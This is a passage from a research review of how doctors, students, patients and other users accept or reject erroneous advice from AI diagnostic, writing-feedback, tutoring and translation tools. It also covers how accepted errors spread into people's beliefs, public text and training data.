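If "valid" counts as acceptance, the rates of 95% and 87% give a d′ of about 0.5, similar to that of the data science students judging suggestions for their own proposals. The criterion is about −1.4, compared with −0.6 for the students, so the participants were much more willing to approve. They also risked less by calling an answer valid in a survey than the students did by putting a suggestion into their own coursework.

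The doctors' answers got the lowest marks for validity and trust, perhaps partly because they were badly written. One doctor's advice on taping an athlete's fingers was full of typos and awkward sentences, while the AI's answer was tidy and vague. In another case, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that a collapsed lung is the usual cause and described how a drainage tube treats it. The AI said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader without medical training could easily prefer the AI's clear sentence to the doctor's dense explanation, just as readers of translations tend to believe fluent prose.

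Shekar and colleagues conclude that the public trusts inaccurate AI answers too much, but an answer could be labeled "low accuracy" even if three of the four physicians had rated it possibly accurate and none had rated it inaccurate. These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have affected their ratings. Six other physicians, who rated answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI and the doctors. So some of the participants' approval of "low accuracy" answers may have been justified.

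In the third experiment, people were told that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by an AI. These labels had little effect overall. People trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but the doctor label did not increase their trust in the low-accuracy answers.

The participants only imagined being patients, so the researchers did not observe how they would respond to a real symptom. Their ratings for looking up more information were fairly high for every kind of answer, so many of them may not have intended to act on one reply alone. GPT-3 is also far weaker than current chatbots, which should make fewer mistakes. Shekar and colleagues expect the problem to persist because newer models can still produce false information, and people who cannot recognise mistakes are no more likely to catch them when they are rare.

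### The cost of refusing good advice

Experiments that plant errors in AI advice measure the harm of accepting wrong advice. Doctors can also do harm by rejecting correct advice, and that harm grows as AI becomes more accurate.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to use their usual resources with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians given the model therefore had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which clinicians improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but again did no better than the AI alone.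 In the Pakistani trial where access to a model raised scores by 27.5 points, the model alone scored another 11.5 points higher.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians recognise rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' performance. When the model's answers were biased, most of the benefit disappeared. The doctors who gain most from good advice may therefore also have the most trouble recognising bad advice, as may the weaker writers who gain most from correct grammar flags.

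The largest reported differences between AI and doctors come from difficult cases. Medical Economics, a magazine for physicians, described two such comparisons in August 2026. In one, which used 56 difficult cases, Microsoft's diagnostic system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In the other, OpenAI's ChatGPT o3 ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians reviewed 302 of those cases and did so in 15.9%.

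Suppose a physician who is right in 16 of 100 hard cases works with an AI that is right in 60, and their mistakes are independent. The AI would be right in about 50 of the cases the physician got wrong, and wrong in about 6 of those the physician got right. If the physician responded to advice as the dermatologists did to CORA, they would correct 32 mistakes and lose 2 right answers, ending with 46 right diagnoses. If they accepted all of the AI's advice, they would end with 60, so 14 more patients would be diagnosed correctly. In serious illness, a delayed diagnosis can be fatal.

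The calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine. A doctor might reasonably follow an AI that recommends one more blood test and question the same AI when it recommends surgery. Test cases may also leave out things a doctor learns by examining a patient. In practice, a generalist with a difficult case would normally call a specialist. Still, a hospital that taught its doctors only to distrust AI could end up with more wrong diagnoses.

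Doctors may defer to AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who reject AI advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor aware of this risk might follow advice they doubt.

### Planted and real error rates

Most of these studies contain far more wrong advice than a useful product would give, because researchers need enough mistakes to measure.

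| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 cases | Written by experts for the study |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40, after 10 right suggestions | Chosen for a simulated AI |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases from a biased model | Bias chosen by the researchers |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | Inserted into ChatGPT's advice |
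| Chen and colleagues, in AuntMinnie | 28 of 60 cases | Real errors, deliberately over-represented |
| Chanda and colleagues | 92 of 736 decisions | The AI's own errors |

The number of patients harmed depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how often doctors follow its wrong advice. If doctors follow half of all wrong advice, an AI that is wrong in 50 of 100 cases misleads them 25 times, and one that is wrong in 2 of 100 misleads them once. In the mammography study by Chen and colleagues, 40 of the 60 women had cancer. In ordinary screening very few women do, so someone reading mammograms would seldom see a cancer that the AI had missed. The fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39% applies only to those rare cases.

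Doctors may also respond differently when mistakes are rare. In Zijlstra's experiments with writing aids, people accepted more advice from a more reliable aid. A radiologist who has seen a thousand correct suggestions in a row may therefore be more likely to follow the next wrong one than a study participant who has just seen several mistakes. In this respect, experiments with many planted errors could understate how often doctors follow wrong advice in practice.

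Evidence from real use does not fully match that prediction. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. That acceptance rate is well below the rates in most of the experiments with scans. Clinicians on a ward may know more about the patient than a short case history can include, and many doctors learn to read electrocardiograms early in their training.

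Researchers can plant errors in any case, including those that doctors find easy, whereas an AI's own errors are more likely to fall on hard cases. Before seeing any advice, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were wrong in 48% of the decisions where CORA was wrong, compared with 27% of those where it was right. CORA's errors therefore tended to fall on questions where the physicians were less able to correct it.

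## What students' revisions show about wrong writing feedback

Records of students revising their own essays with a writing tool show how people respond to a real product's mistakes, in roughly the proportion it makes them, rather than to errors planted by a researcher. Researchers collect each student's first draft, the tool's comments and the revised draft. Some also record the screen, then play the recording back and ask the student to explain each decision.

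Two people who know the language well then usually judge whether each comment points to a real error and whether the student acted on it. Hoang and Storch (2024), in *How Do EFL Learners Process and Uptake Criterion Automated Corrective Feedback?*, distinguish students who change nothing after a false flag from students who change nothing after a correct one. A simple count of ignored comments would mix the first group's good decisions with the second group's bad ones.

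Many tools mark a phrase without proposing a replacement, so these researchers generally count any related change as uptake, even if the new version is no better. Their figures measure how often students act on a comment, not just how often they accept a suggested correction.

### How often the tools are wrong

A tool can have high accuracy but low coverage. Accuracy here means precision, the share of flags that are right, and coverage means recall, the share of errors flagged. If an essay has 50 errors and a checker flags 20 passages, 18 of them correctly, its accuracy is 90% and its coverage is 36%.

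In the older studies that Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) review in *Impact of prompt sophistication on ChatGPT's output for automated written corrective feedback*, Grammarly's accuracy ranged from 67% to over 90%, and its coverage from 30% to 66%. The accuracy of Pigai, a checker that many Chinese universities use, ranged from 46% to over 90%. Some of this spread probably comes from differences in the essays and in what each team counted as an error. Developers have often set minimum targets for accuracy but not for coverage, because false flags disrupt users. Coverage also varies between products. Ranalli and Yamashita (2022), in *Automated written corrective feedback*, found that Grammarly flagged ten times as many common types of second-language error as Microsoft's checker did in the same student texts.

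Luo and colleagues then ran their own test on 30 short essays by Chinese undergraduates, in which they had found 334 errors. They gave the essays to Grammarly and to ChatGPT-4 with three prompts. The first prompt was a simple request, the second added definitions of 15 error categories, and the third also gave an example of each. The last two columns here are calculated from the published figures.

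| Tool | Passages flagged | Accuracy | Coverage | False flags | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4, simple prompt | 35 | 94% | 10% | about 2 | about 301 |
| ChatGPT-4, with definitions | 112 | 98% | 33% | about 2 | about 224 |
| ChatGPT-4, with definitions and examples | 196 | 94% | 55% | about 12 | about 150 |
| Grammarly | 137 | 85% | 35% | about 21 | about 218 |

With the simple prompt, nearly everything ChatGPT flagged was a real error, but it missed nine in ten errors. A learner who checked a few of its comments would find them reliable and might conclude that the rest of the essay was fine. The best prompt required a teacher's knowledge of the errors Chinese learners make, which a learner would have to get from someone else. Even with that prompt, ChatGPT found only 5 of the 20 errors with articles and similar words, while Grammarly found 11.

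The accuracy figures may make the tools look better than they are. Luo and colleagues judged only whether a flag pointed to a real error, not whether the proposed correction was right. They also excluded flags on correct text if the suggested change introduced no new language error. The change from "pay" to "pays" in the landlord's sentence could have been excluded this way, because the new sentence is grammatical but means something else. Newer models than ChatGPT-4 probably find more errors, but a learner would still need to know how often they change the meaning of a correct sentence.

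Longer assignments call for comments on content and sources as well as grammar. Lo, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Stretching AI's reach*, checked 333 comments that GPT-4 Turbo had written on 37 students' research reports and judged 46 comments (13.8%) inaccurate. The typical mistake was a missed error, in which GPT-4 Turbo praised something the student had not done, such as formatting the citations consistently or including a reference list.

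The system's comments were wrong far more often on referencing than on other topics. Each report received one comment on each of nine criteria. Of the 37 comments on referencing, 29 were wrong (78%), compared with 17 of the other 296 (about 6%). Students who knew this could ignore the comments on referencing, but knowing only the overall error rate would lead them to trust those comments far too much. Of the 46 wrong comments, 37 gave no example from the student's text, so the student had nothing specific to check. Lo and colleagues interviewed six of the students but did not measure how many of the wrong comments students followed.

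### How often students act on false flags

Some classroom records seem to show very little deference. *L2 learners' engagement with automated feedback* (Liu and Yu, 2022) reports that students in Bai and Hu's 2017 study acted on only 11.5% of Pigai's feedback. Luo and colleagues cite the same 2017 study for Pigai's lowest accuracy figure, 46%.

Together, these two numbers put an upper limit on the acceptance rate for wrong comments, though neither measures it directly. If both cover the same comments, the students acted on at most about 21% of Pigai's wrong comments, and would have reached that figure only if they had never acted on a right one. The same assumption implies that they ignored at least 75% of the right comments.

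Lavolette, Polio and Kahng (2015), in *The Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Feedback*, studied 32 students at a US university, most of them Chinese speakers, who revised essays with Criterion, a tool that marks errors and scores each essay. Of Criterion's 1,540 flags, 75% were right, 14% marked a real error but mislabeled it, and 11% marked correct text. In a sample of ten essays, Criterion also missed 46% of the clauses that contained errors, counting each main clause and its dependent clauses as one.

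When Criterion was right, students made a related change 73% of the time. When it flagged correct text, they did so 56% of the time (63 of 112 cases). These rates give a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.4, even though Lavolette and colleagues had warned the students about false flags and shown them examples in a 70-minute training session.

The students also did not respond most to the most reliable kinds of flag. Criterion's flags for capital letters were right 97% of the time, but students acted on only 59% of the correct ones. Its flags for unnecessary articles were right 58% of the time, and students acted on 77% of the correct ones. They may have thought capital letters unimportant, or may have been less sure of their use of articles, which many learners find hard.

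By the fourth essay, the share of correct flags that students acted on had risen from 66% to 85% in a group that received feedback immediately, and from 69% to 79% in a group that waited for it. Lavolette and colleagues did not report a matching trend for false flags, so the students may have become better judges of the flags or just more willing to follow the software. Their first drafts did not become more accurate.

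Liu and Yu tracked the eye movements of 24 English majors at a Chinese university as they revised essays in Write & Improve, a free tool from Cambridge. The tool gives three types of feedback, from a suggested correction to a coloured background that marks a whole sentence as weak.

| Type of feedback | Number | Accurate | Acted on when accurate | Acted on when wrong | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
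| Explanation and suggested correction | 150 | 83% | 94% | 81% | 0.6 |
| Marked word with a brief explanation | 109 | 55% | 75% | 64% | 0.3 |
| Shaded sentence | 438 | 94% | 72% | 69% | 0.1 |

None of the differences between accurate and wrong feedback was statistically significant. With only 25 to 49 wrong comments of each type, the study could have missed a moderate ability among students to tell wrong feedback from accurate feedback. But it is fairly clear that the students acted on most of the wrong feedback.

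Students most often acted on feedback that suggested a correction, whether or not the correction was right. Feedback that only flagged a phrase could still make their writing worse, because they had to come up with their own correction. The feedback tool Write & Improve marked the phrase "according to" in many essays, although both human judges considered it acceptable. All but two of the students changed it, some to "based on" or "as shown in", and the judges rated every change unsuccessful. Students said their teachers had never objected to the phrase. One changed it to "based on" but admitted having no idea whether the two differed.

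The students seemed to notice that something was odd. They spent an average of 29 seconds on each wrongly marked word and 19 on each correctly marked one, though this difference could be due to chance. In interviews, they said the wrong flags on words were harder to deal with. Even when they doubted a flag, they seldom left the text unchanged. With only 30 minutes and no dictionary, they had few ways to check whether a flag was right.

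### Two students who left false flags alone

Hoang and Storch report a very different result with Criterion, the same software that Lavolette and colleagues used. Criterion made 84 comments on essays by two diligent second-year English majors in Vietnam, and 20 of those comments were false flags. The students left the text unchanged after 19 of the 20 false flags and acted on about 88% of the comments that pointed to real errors, which gives a d′ of about 2.8.

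Some of the false flags were easy to dismiss, such as Criterion's suggestion in one essay that "your ability" might need to be "you're ability". Others took more work to assess. When Criterion labelled a complete sentence a fragment, Nhien looked up "fragment", returned to the sentence twice more and put it through Google Translate to see whether it made sense. She still was not sure what was wrong with it, so she left it unchanged. For another comment, she checked in a dictionary whether "law" could be plural.

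The student had more trouble when Criterion flagged a phrase that was wrong but misidentified the error. She had written "raising people's aware" instead of "raising people's awareness". Criterion objected to the apostrophe, which drew her attention away from the incorrect word, and she changed the phrase to "raising aware of everyone".

Trang once accepted a Criterion comment she disagreed with. She added a comma that a former teacher had told her was optional, because she thought following Criterion could raise her mark. When a tool also scores the essay, students have a reason to follow its feedback whether or not it is right.

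Two students are too few to show how common such care is. Each spoke her thoughts aloud during one revision session, which may have made her more careful. Still, the two cases show that learners with good English, time and a dictionary can reject nearly all of a tool's false flags.

Evidence on how much the learner's level matters is mixed. Liu and Yu describe a study by Koltovskaia of two learners using Grammarly. The stronger learner looked things up online, while the weaker one was overwhelmed and accepted suggestions blindly. In *Automated written corrective feedback*, Ranalli (2018) gave 82 learners from two successive writing courses a correction task, controlling the specificity and accuracy of the feedback. Course level made no significant difference in most of his analyses. However, the task measured how well students corrected errors, so it does not show how often each group would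 accept a false flag in its own writing. The two courses may also have been too close in level to reveal an effect.

### Students who rejected ChatGPT's comments

Two papers on ChatGPT's feedback seem to contradict the idea that learners defer to AI. In *Unpacking the Rejection of L2 Students Toward ChatGPT-Generated Feedback* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 45 university students rejected 45.9% of the feedback. In *L2 students' barriers in engaging with form and content-focused AI-generated feedback* (Ziqi, Xinhua and colleagues, 2026), 45 students rejected about 38%.

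These two results are probably not independent. The papers share three authors, and both describe 45 students in a computer science programme who asked ChatGPT for feedback on argumentative writing. If both papers draw on the same 357 comments, classifying only 29 of them differently would account for the gap. A researcher could reasonably count some replies as either accepting or rejecting a comment. For example, one student agreed with a request for more detail but did not follow it, because it would have put the essay over the word limit. The papers may also cover different assignments, since one refers to essays and the other to a report.

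The breakdown by type needs care too. Ziqi and colleagues give these counts:

| Subject of the comment | Accepted | Argued with | Ignored | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form, such as grammar and word choice | 92 | 21 | 22 | 32% |
| Content, such as arguments and evidence | 130 | 57 | 35 | 41% |

Chen and colleagues give rejection rates of 58.7% for content and 41.3% for form. These add up to 100%, which suggests that they are shares of all rejected comments. If so, they don't show which kind students rejected more often. If the mix of comments was also the same as in the other paper, students rejected comments on form more often (about 50%) than comments on content (about 43%).

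The counts from Ziqi and colleagues fit the idea that people defer more to feedback when they know less about its subject. The students had already covered the essay topic, whether AI would replace human workers, in another course. They disputed 26% of the comments on content but only 16% of those on form. However, comments on content are also more a matter of opinion, so even an expert writer might dispute more of them.

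Neither paper shows whether the comments students rejected were the wrong ones, because the researchers did not judge which comments were correct. If 36 of the 357 comments were wrong, a 38% rejection rate could mean that students rejected all 36 along with 99 good ones, or that they accepted all 36 and rejected 135 good ones. It could also mean that they rejected comments at random, in which case they would have accepted about 22 of the wrong ones.

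The reasons students gave were often unrelated to accuracy. They complained that ChatGPT made too many suggestions at once, repeated itself or did not say which sentence it meant. About two-thirds of the complaints that its feedback was useless were about comments that misread what the writer meant, which may well have been bad advice. Only about a tenth were about comments that were irrelevant or pointed out mistakes that were not in the essay. The students were using ChatGPT-3.5 in 2023, and the researchers had asked them to reply to every comment and encouraged them to argue if they disagreed, which students using a chatbot alone are not told to do.

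### When the tool passes faulty work

When feedback software misses an error, the student gets no comment to reject. In *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues studied such missed errors in science lessons for 13- and 14-year-olds in the United States. Students used a simulated roller coaster to learn about energy, then wrote an essay explaining their design. Software called PyrEval checked each essay for six key ideas and showed a green tick for each one it found and a question mark for each one it did not. A separate column showed PyrEval's estimated accuracy for each idea, and the students knew that the software could be wrong.

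Dey and colleagues checked the first and revised essays of 60 students. PyrEval was wrong in 91 of its 360 judgements on the first drafts. In 67 of these, it credited students with an idea they had left out, which Dey and colleagues call a false positive. In the other 24, it reported an idea as missing when it was there.

| PyrEval's judgement | Cases | Students revised the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly reported as missing | 81 | about 58 (72%) |
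| Wrongly reported as missing (false flag) | 24 | 22 (92%) |
| Wrongly credited (missed error) | 67 | 15 (22%) |

The first row follows from the published totals. Students were, if anything, more likely to respond to a false flag than to a correct one, so their d′ was about −0.8. This does not necessarily mean they had poor judgement, since they could easily repeat an idea they had already explained but might not have understood one they had left out. The difference could also be partly chance, as there were only 24 false flags. Acting on a false flag probably did less harm here than in grammar, because repeating an explanation of energy does not make an essay wrong.

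The missed errors were more frequent and did more harm. If students had responded to the 67 missing ideas as they did to those the software correctly flagged, they would have tried to add about 48 of them instead of 15. But Dey and colleagues had no group that revised without feedback, so it is unclear how much of this gap was due to deference to the green tick. The study also does not show how often students revised ideas that PyrEval had correctly credited. If that rate was also about 22%, the 15 revisions would not be evidence that any student had noticed a wrong tick.

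Among the 34 students with complete test scores, those who left more of these gaps did not do significantly worse on a later physics test, although an earlier study of an automatic grader had found such a link. The group was small, and the students had also learned about energy from activities other than the essay.

### Why classrooms and experiments disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement between classroom studies and experiments comes from comparing different measures. The classroom figures that suggest students judge feedback independently, such as 11.5% uptake of Pigai's feedback or 38% rejection of ChatGPT's, combine right and wrong advice, while experiments with planted errors usually report acceptance of wrong advice alone. Classroom studies that separate the two often find results similar to those from experiments. In these studies, students acted on 56% of Criterion's false flags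 and on 64% to 81% of Write & Improve's wrong comments about words. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions for their own proposals.

The effort needed to follow advice explains some of the remaining difference. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students could accept a suggestion as easily as they could reject it. A student who receives a paragraph of advice from ChatGPT has to find the relevant sentence and rewrite it, so the easiest response is to do nothing. Low uptake may reflect tiredness or a full timetable rather than distrust. The same student might accept the same advice at once if they could apply it with a button. Liu and Yu's results fit this explanation, since uptake was highest for suggestions that students could copy straight into the text.

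Students revising their own work also know what they meant to say, so they can object when a correction changes their meaning. Galletta and colleagues' participants could not do this because they were given someone else's business letter. But a learner's own essay contains many phrases the learner was unsure about, and an incorrect flag on one of them can be very persuasive.

Conditions vary as much among classrooms as between classrooms and laboratories. Nhien could use a dictionary and rejected nearly all her false flags, while Liu and Yu's students could not use one and changed "according to". But the people and software also differed, so this comparison cannot show that the dictionary made the difference. Rewards differ too, since a student may accept doubtful advice for a mark, whereas a participant in an experiment may have no stake in the result.

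Classroom records also lack a comparison group, so nobody knows which correct phrases the same students would have changed without the flags. A classroom study could test this by running a real tool on students' own essays and hiding a random half of its flags. If students changed correct passages far more often when the flags were visible than when they were hidden, the flags would be the cause.

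## How accepted errors spread

A student who changes a correct sentence because software flagged it as wrong spoils only that sentence. If the student also comes to believe the rule behind the flag, the same mistake will appear in later essays written without software. An accepted error can also reach a patient who reads a mistranslated leaflet, or enter published text that developers use to train new systems. People and AI systems can also learn the error from each other repeatedly. Most of the evidence covers a single step along one of these routes, and the longer chains are inferences from those steps.

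### Into the user's own beliefs

Dey and colleagues found no significant link between the errors that PyrEval missed in students' essays and the students' later test scores. Li, Hsu and colleagues, in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (2023), found a clear link in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois. Students read a short piece of code and described in plain English what it did. Software then marked the description right or wrong and showed model answers in either case. Its marks were about 87% accurate, similar to the teaching assistants' marks.

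The analysis covered 29 students who did the practice questions in an interview and 36 who did them in an online survey. To produce enough errors, the researchers set the software to mark two questions right and two wrong regardless of what the student wrote. Students later answered altered versions of the same questions, for example with "less than" changed to "greater than". The percentages in this table are estimates adjusted for differences between students and between questions.

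| Practice answer | Software's mark | Later answer right (interview) | Later answer right (survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 40% | 37% |
| Wrong | Right (missed error) | 29% | 16% |
| Right | Right | 67% | 67% |
| Right | Wrong (false flag) | 62% | 36% |

After the software missed an error, students gave 91 wrong answers to the later questions. In 55 of these, they repeated the original mistake or made more mistakes than before. The students already held the false belief, and the software left it in place by approving it. Because the comparison is with students whose mistakes the software caught, the harm is largely that these students were not corrected.

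False flags did less damage to students' understanding. They made no significant difference in the interviews, where students had to explain their thinking. Students who got the later question wrong after a false flag nearly always still understood the code but described it too vaguely. One student decided from the model answers that writing "from list x" was unnecessary, but the course required that kind of detail.

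In the survey, stronger students' estimated success on the later question fell from 45% to 19% after a missed error, while weaker students' fell from 24% to 11%. The drop was larger for stronger students in percentage points but about the same in proportion. Stronger students were also somewhat less likely to notice that the software had accepted a wrong answer, perhaps because they had been more confident in it.

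A chatbot can also introduce false beliefs. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and planted factual errors in its answers. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 learners had an online textbook and a search engine, and could earn a small bonus by reporting errors. They had about a 15% chance of reporting an error correctly. Learners who saw errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who saw none.

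Learners could consult the chatbot during the practice problems, so they may have copied some of their wrong answers without believing them. But Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning. Some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which is little help to a beginner. Learners who knew the least about statistics also had larger drops in accuracy.

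In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 mathematics learners to feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who received none. They also spent longer on the task and were more confused, and Steinbach and colleagues suggest that they noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant improvement. Perhaps learners stop trusting a tutor that is always wrong but still accept errors from one that is sometimes right. Learners can also check many mathematics answers by working them out again, while medical explanations are harder to check. In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*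 (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones brought no significant gain.

### Mistakes that outlast the tool

People can adopt an AI's mistake even on a task they already know how to do. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, gave participants a simple rule for diagnosing a made-up disease. For half of them, a tissue sample was positive if it contained more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed. A fictitious AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly and mislabelled all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark.

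The rule was easy to apply. In the second experiment (199 participants), people without the AI misjudged only 6% of those ten samples, while people who saw its labels misjudged 35%. After Vicente and Matute switched the AI off, the people who had used it still misjudged 18% of new samples of that type, compared with 5% in the group that had always worked alone. Both groups made almost no mistakes on the other clear-cut samples.

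The result was stronger in the third experiment. People who began with the AI misjudged 37% of the critical samples while using it and 33% after it was turned off. Another group worked alone first and misjudged only 7%, but their error rate rose to 37% once they started using the AI, so practice without it did not protect them. About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

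Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to start looking carefully again after relying on labels, or that they may have learned a new rule from the AI. Results from samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells favour the second explanation. The AI had never labelled such samples and the original rule did not cover them, but people who had used the AI tended to classify them in the direction of its mistakes.

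The experiments tested people immediately afterward, so they do not show whether the false rule would last a week. Participants could also check every label by looking at the sample. A language learner who has accepted "pays" has no such evidence against the mistake, so the belief might last longer, but this is an inference.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) counted an AI tutor's mistakes in ordinary teaching but did not measure what students came to believe. The tutor gave feedback on a mock statistics exam taken by 70 students. Although instructors had given the model the correct answers, 167 of its 2,389 pieces of feedback (7%) contained something wrong, confusing or misleading, an average of more than two per student. The paper warns of a "silent" effect on learning when students do not notice such mistakes, which is plausible given the experiments above.

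The rate of wrong feedback can be much higher. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children solved programming tasks with a Gemini tutor that could see their screens. Of 1,170 classroom responses, 555 concerned work that contained an error, and the tutor missed the error in 371 of those, or two-thirds. It flagged a nonexistent error in 48 of the 1,170 responses. One unfixed block of code could account for several of these responses, so the number of separate mistakes may be lower. In a smaller pilot, the tutor had missed 8 of 45.

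An error can also change what a learner believes about the task. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who repeatedly asked a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 to fix faulty code. The chatbot eventually replied that the code had no fault. The student closed the session and left the experiment, but nobody knows whether the student believed the reply.

### To people who depend on the output

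A mistranslation may harm someone who did not choose the software and may not know that anyone used it. Emergency departments are a common setting, because patients go home with written instructions about medicines, warning signs and follow-up visits. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* that many hospitals have no way to get these instructions translated, so staff resort to Google Translate. An earlier study had suggested that it was highly accurate for Spanish and Chinese. Because a result for Spanish may not hold for other languages, Taira and colleagues asked native speakers to assess translations of 20 common phrases in seven languages, including Armenian, Farsi and Tagalog.

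Newer comparisons confirm that the quality of AI translation depends on the language. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and professional translations of 148 sections from 34 sets of instructions. In Spanish, the AI was "noninferior" on some measures, meaning no worse than the professionals by more than a set margin. In Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, it was consistently worse. A hospital that tested its software only in Spanish could therefore greatly overestimate the quality of the translations its Somali-speaking patients receive.

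The choice of tool may matter too. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* tested three tools in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 produced no harmful translations, while Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful output in two categories. Most differences in overall performance were not statistically significant. Translators found poor syntax and mistranslated medical terms and abbreviations in all three tools' output.

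A small error rate per sentence can become a large one per leaflet. If 2% of sentences are dangerously wrong and the errors are independent, a leaflet of 20 sentences has a 33% chance of containing at least one. If the hospital translates a standard leaflet once and prints it for everyone, any such error reaches every patient who speaks that language.

If the sentence is fluent but gives the wrong dose, neither the nurse nor the patient is likely to catch the error, because the nurse cannot read the Somali and the patient has not seen the English.

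This can also happen in public services other than hospitals. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nunes Vieira, which found that public service professionals in the UK often use machine translation at work without formal training. Training could teach them which messages need an interpreter, though it would not enable them to read the output.

In the hospital studies, qualified readers judged some software-generated instructions dangerous, but researchers did not track what patients did at home. How often patients act on such instructions depends on what else they know, whether a relative reads English, and whether a pharmacist repeats the dose aloud.

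### Into public text and training data

The Virginia health department published a mistranslation on its website telling Spanish speakers that the vaccine was "not necessary". Developers of translation software and language models collect text from the web, so an error like this can end up in the training data for later systems, with nothing in the sentence to show that a machine wrote it.

The risk should be greatest for languages with few writers. Someone who speaks no Greenlandic, for example, might use software to produce encyclopaedia articles in it. Adding 10,000 faulty sentences to a collection of 10 million good ones would make 0.1% of the total faulty, but adding them to a collection of 40,000 good ones would make 20% faulty. A small language also has fewer readers who might notice the errors and correct them. The actual damage would also depend on how well developers filter their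 data.

Laboratory evidence shows that a system can enlarge an error in its training data. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had 50 people view groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judge whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

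The program amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. Suppose the answers were random except for a slight preference, with 53% "sad" and 47% "happy". The faces would not help a program predict these answers, so its best strategy would be to answer "sad" every time, which would match 53% of them. Glickman and Sharot's program did this when they trained it on labels of this kind. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same slight bias, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

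Users who cannot check corrections are inconsistent in which ones they accept, so their acceptance is a poor source of training labels. In the study by Lavolette and colleagues, students acted on 56% of Criterion's false flags. Suppose a developer used this data for training and counted every accepted correction as a good one. Because students acted on most of the false flags, a program trained to predict the usual response could learn to treat all of them as correct.

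Published output can also influence people who never use the system. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold only about 44% of such jobs. The researchers then asked 100 people to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces. People chose white men more often after seeing some of the generated images, but not after seeing abstract patterns instead.

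### Through repeated exchange between people and AI

Glickman and Sharot next tested whether the program that had learned to overestimate sadness would pass that bias on to people. New participants judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could then change theirs. They changed their answer in about 33% of the cases where the program's answer differed.

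More importantly, their first answers changed, even though they gave each one before seeing the program's answer for that group. They answered "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. They started with no lasting bias and ended with a larger bias than the people whose answers had trained the program.

When participants went through the same procedure with other people's answers instead of a program's, they switched in only 11% of disagreements, and their first answers did not drift. The program had more influence partly because its answers were more biased than people's, and partly because they were labeled as coming from a program. When participants believed that the program was another person, their share of "more sad" answers reached only 55%.

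In these experiments, the error passed from people to a program and then to other people. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the program on the second group's answers, so the claim that the bias keeps growing with each round is an extrapolation. The bias might instead level off, especially if some people in each round can see the right answer.

Working with an accurate algorithm can also improve people's judgement. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of a set of moving dots was travelling to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, the average error in their own first estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. After they worked with an algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high, their own estimates rose by about 2 points. Making a tool more accurate may therefore also make its users' own judgements more accurate.

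Participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal. Asking users whether a tool has changed their thinking may therefore miss cases where it has made it worse.

### Why agreement among users is not a check

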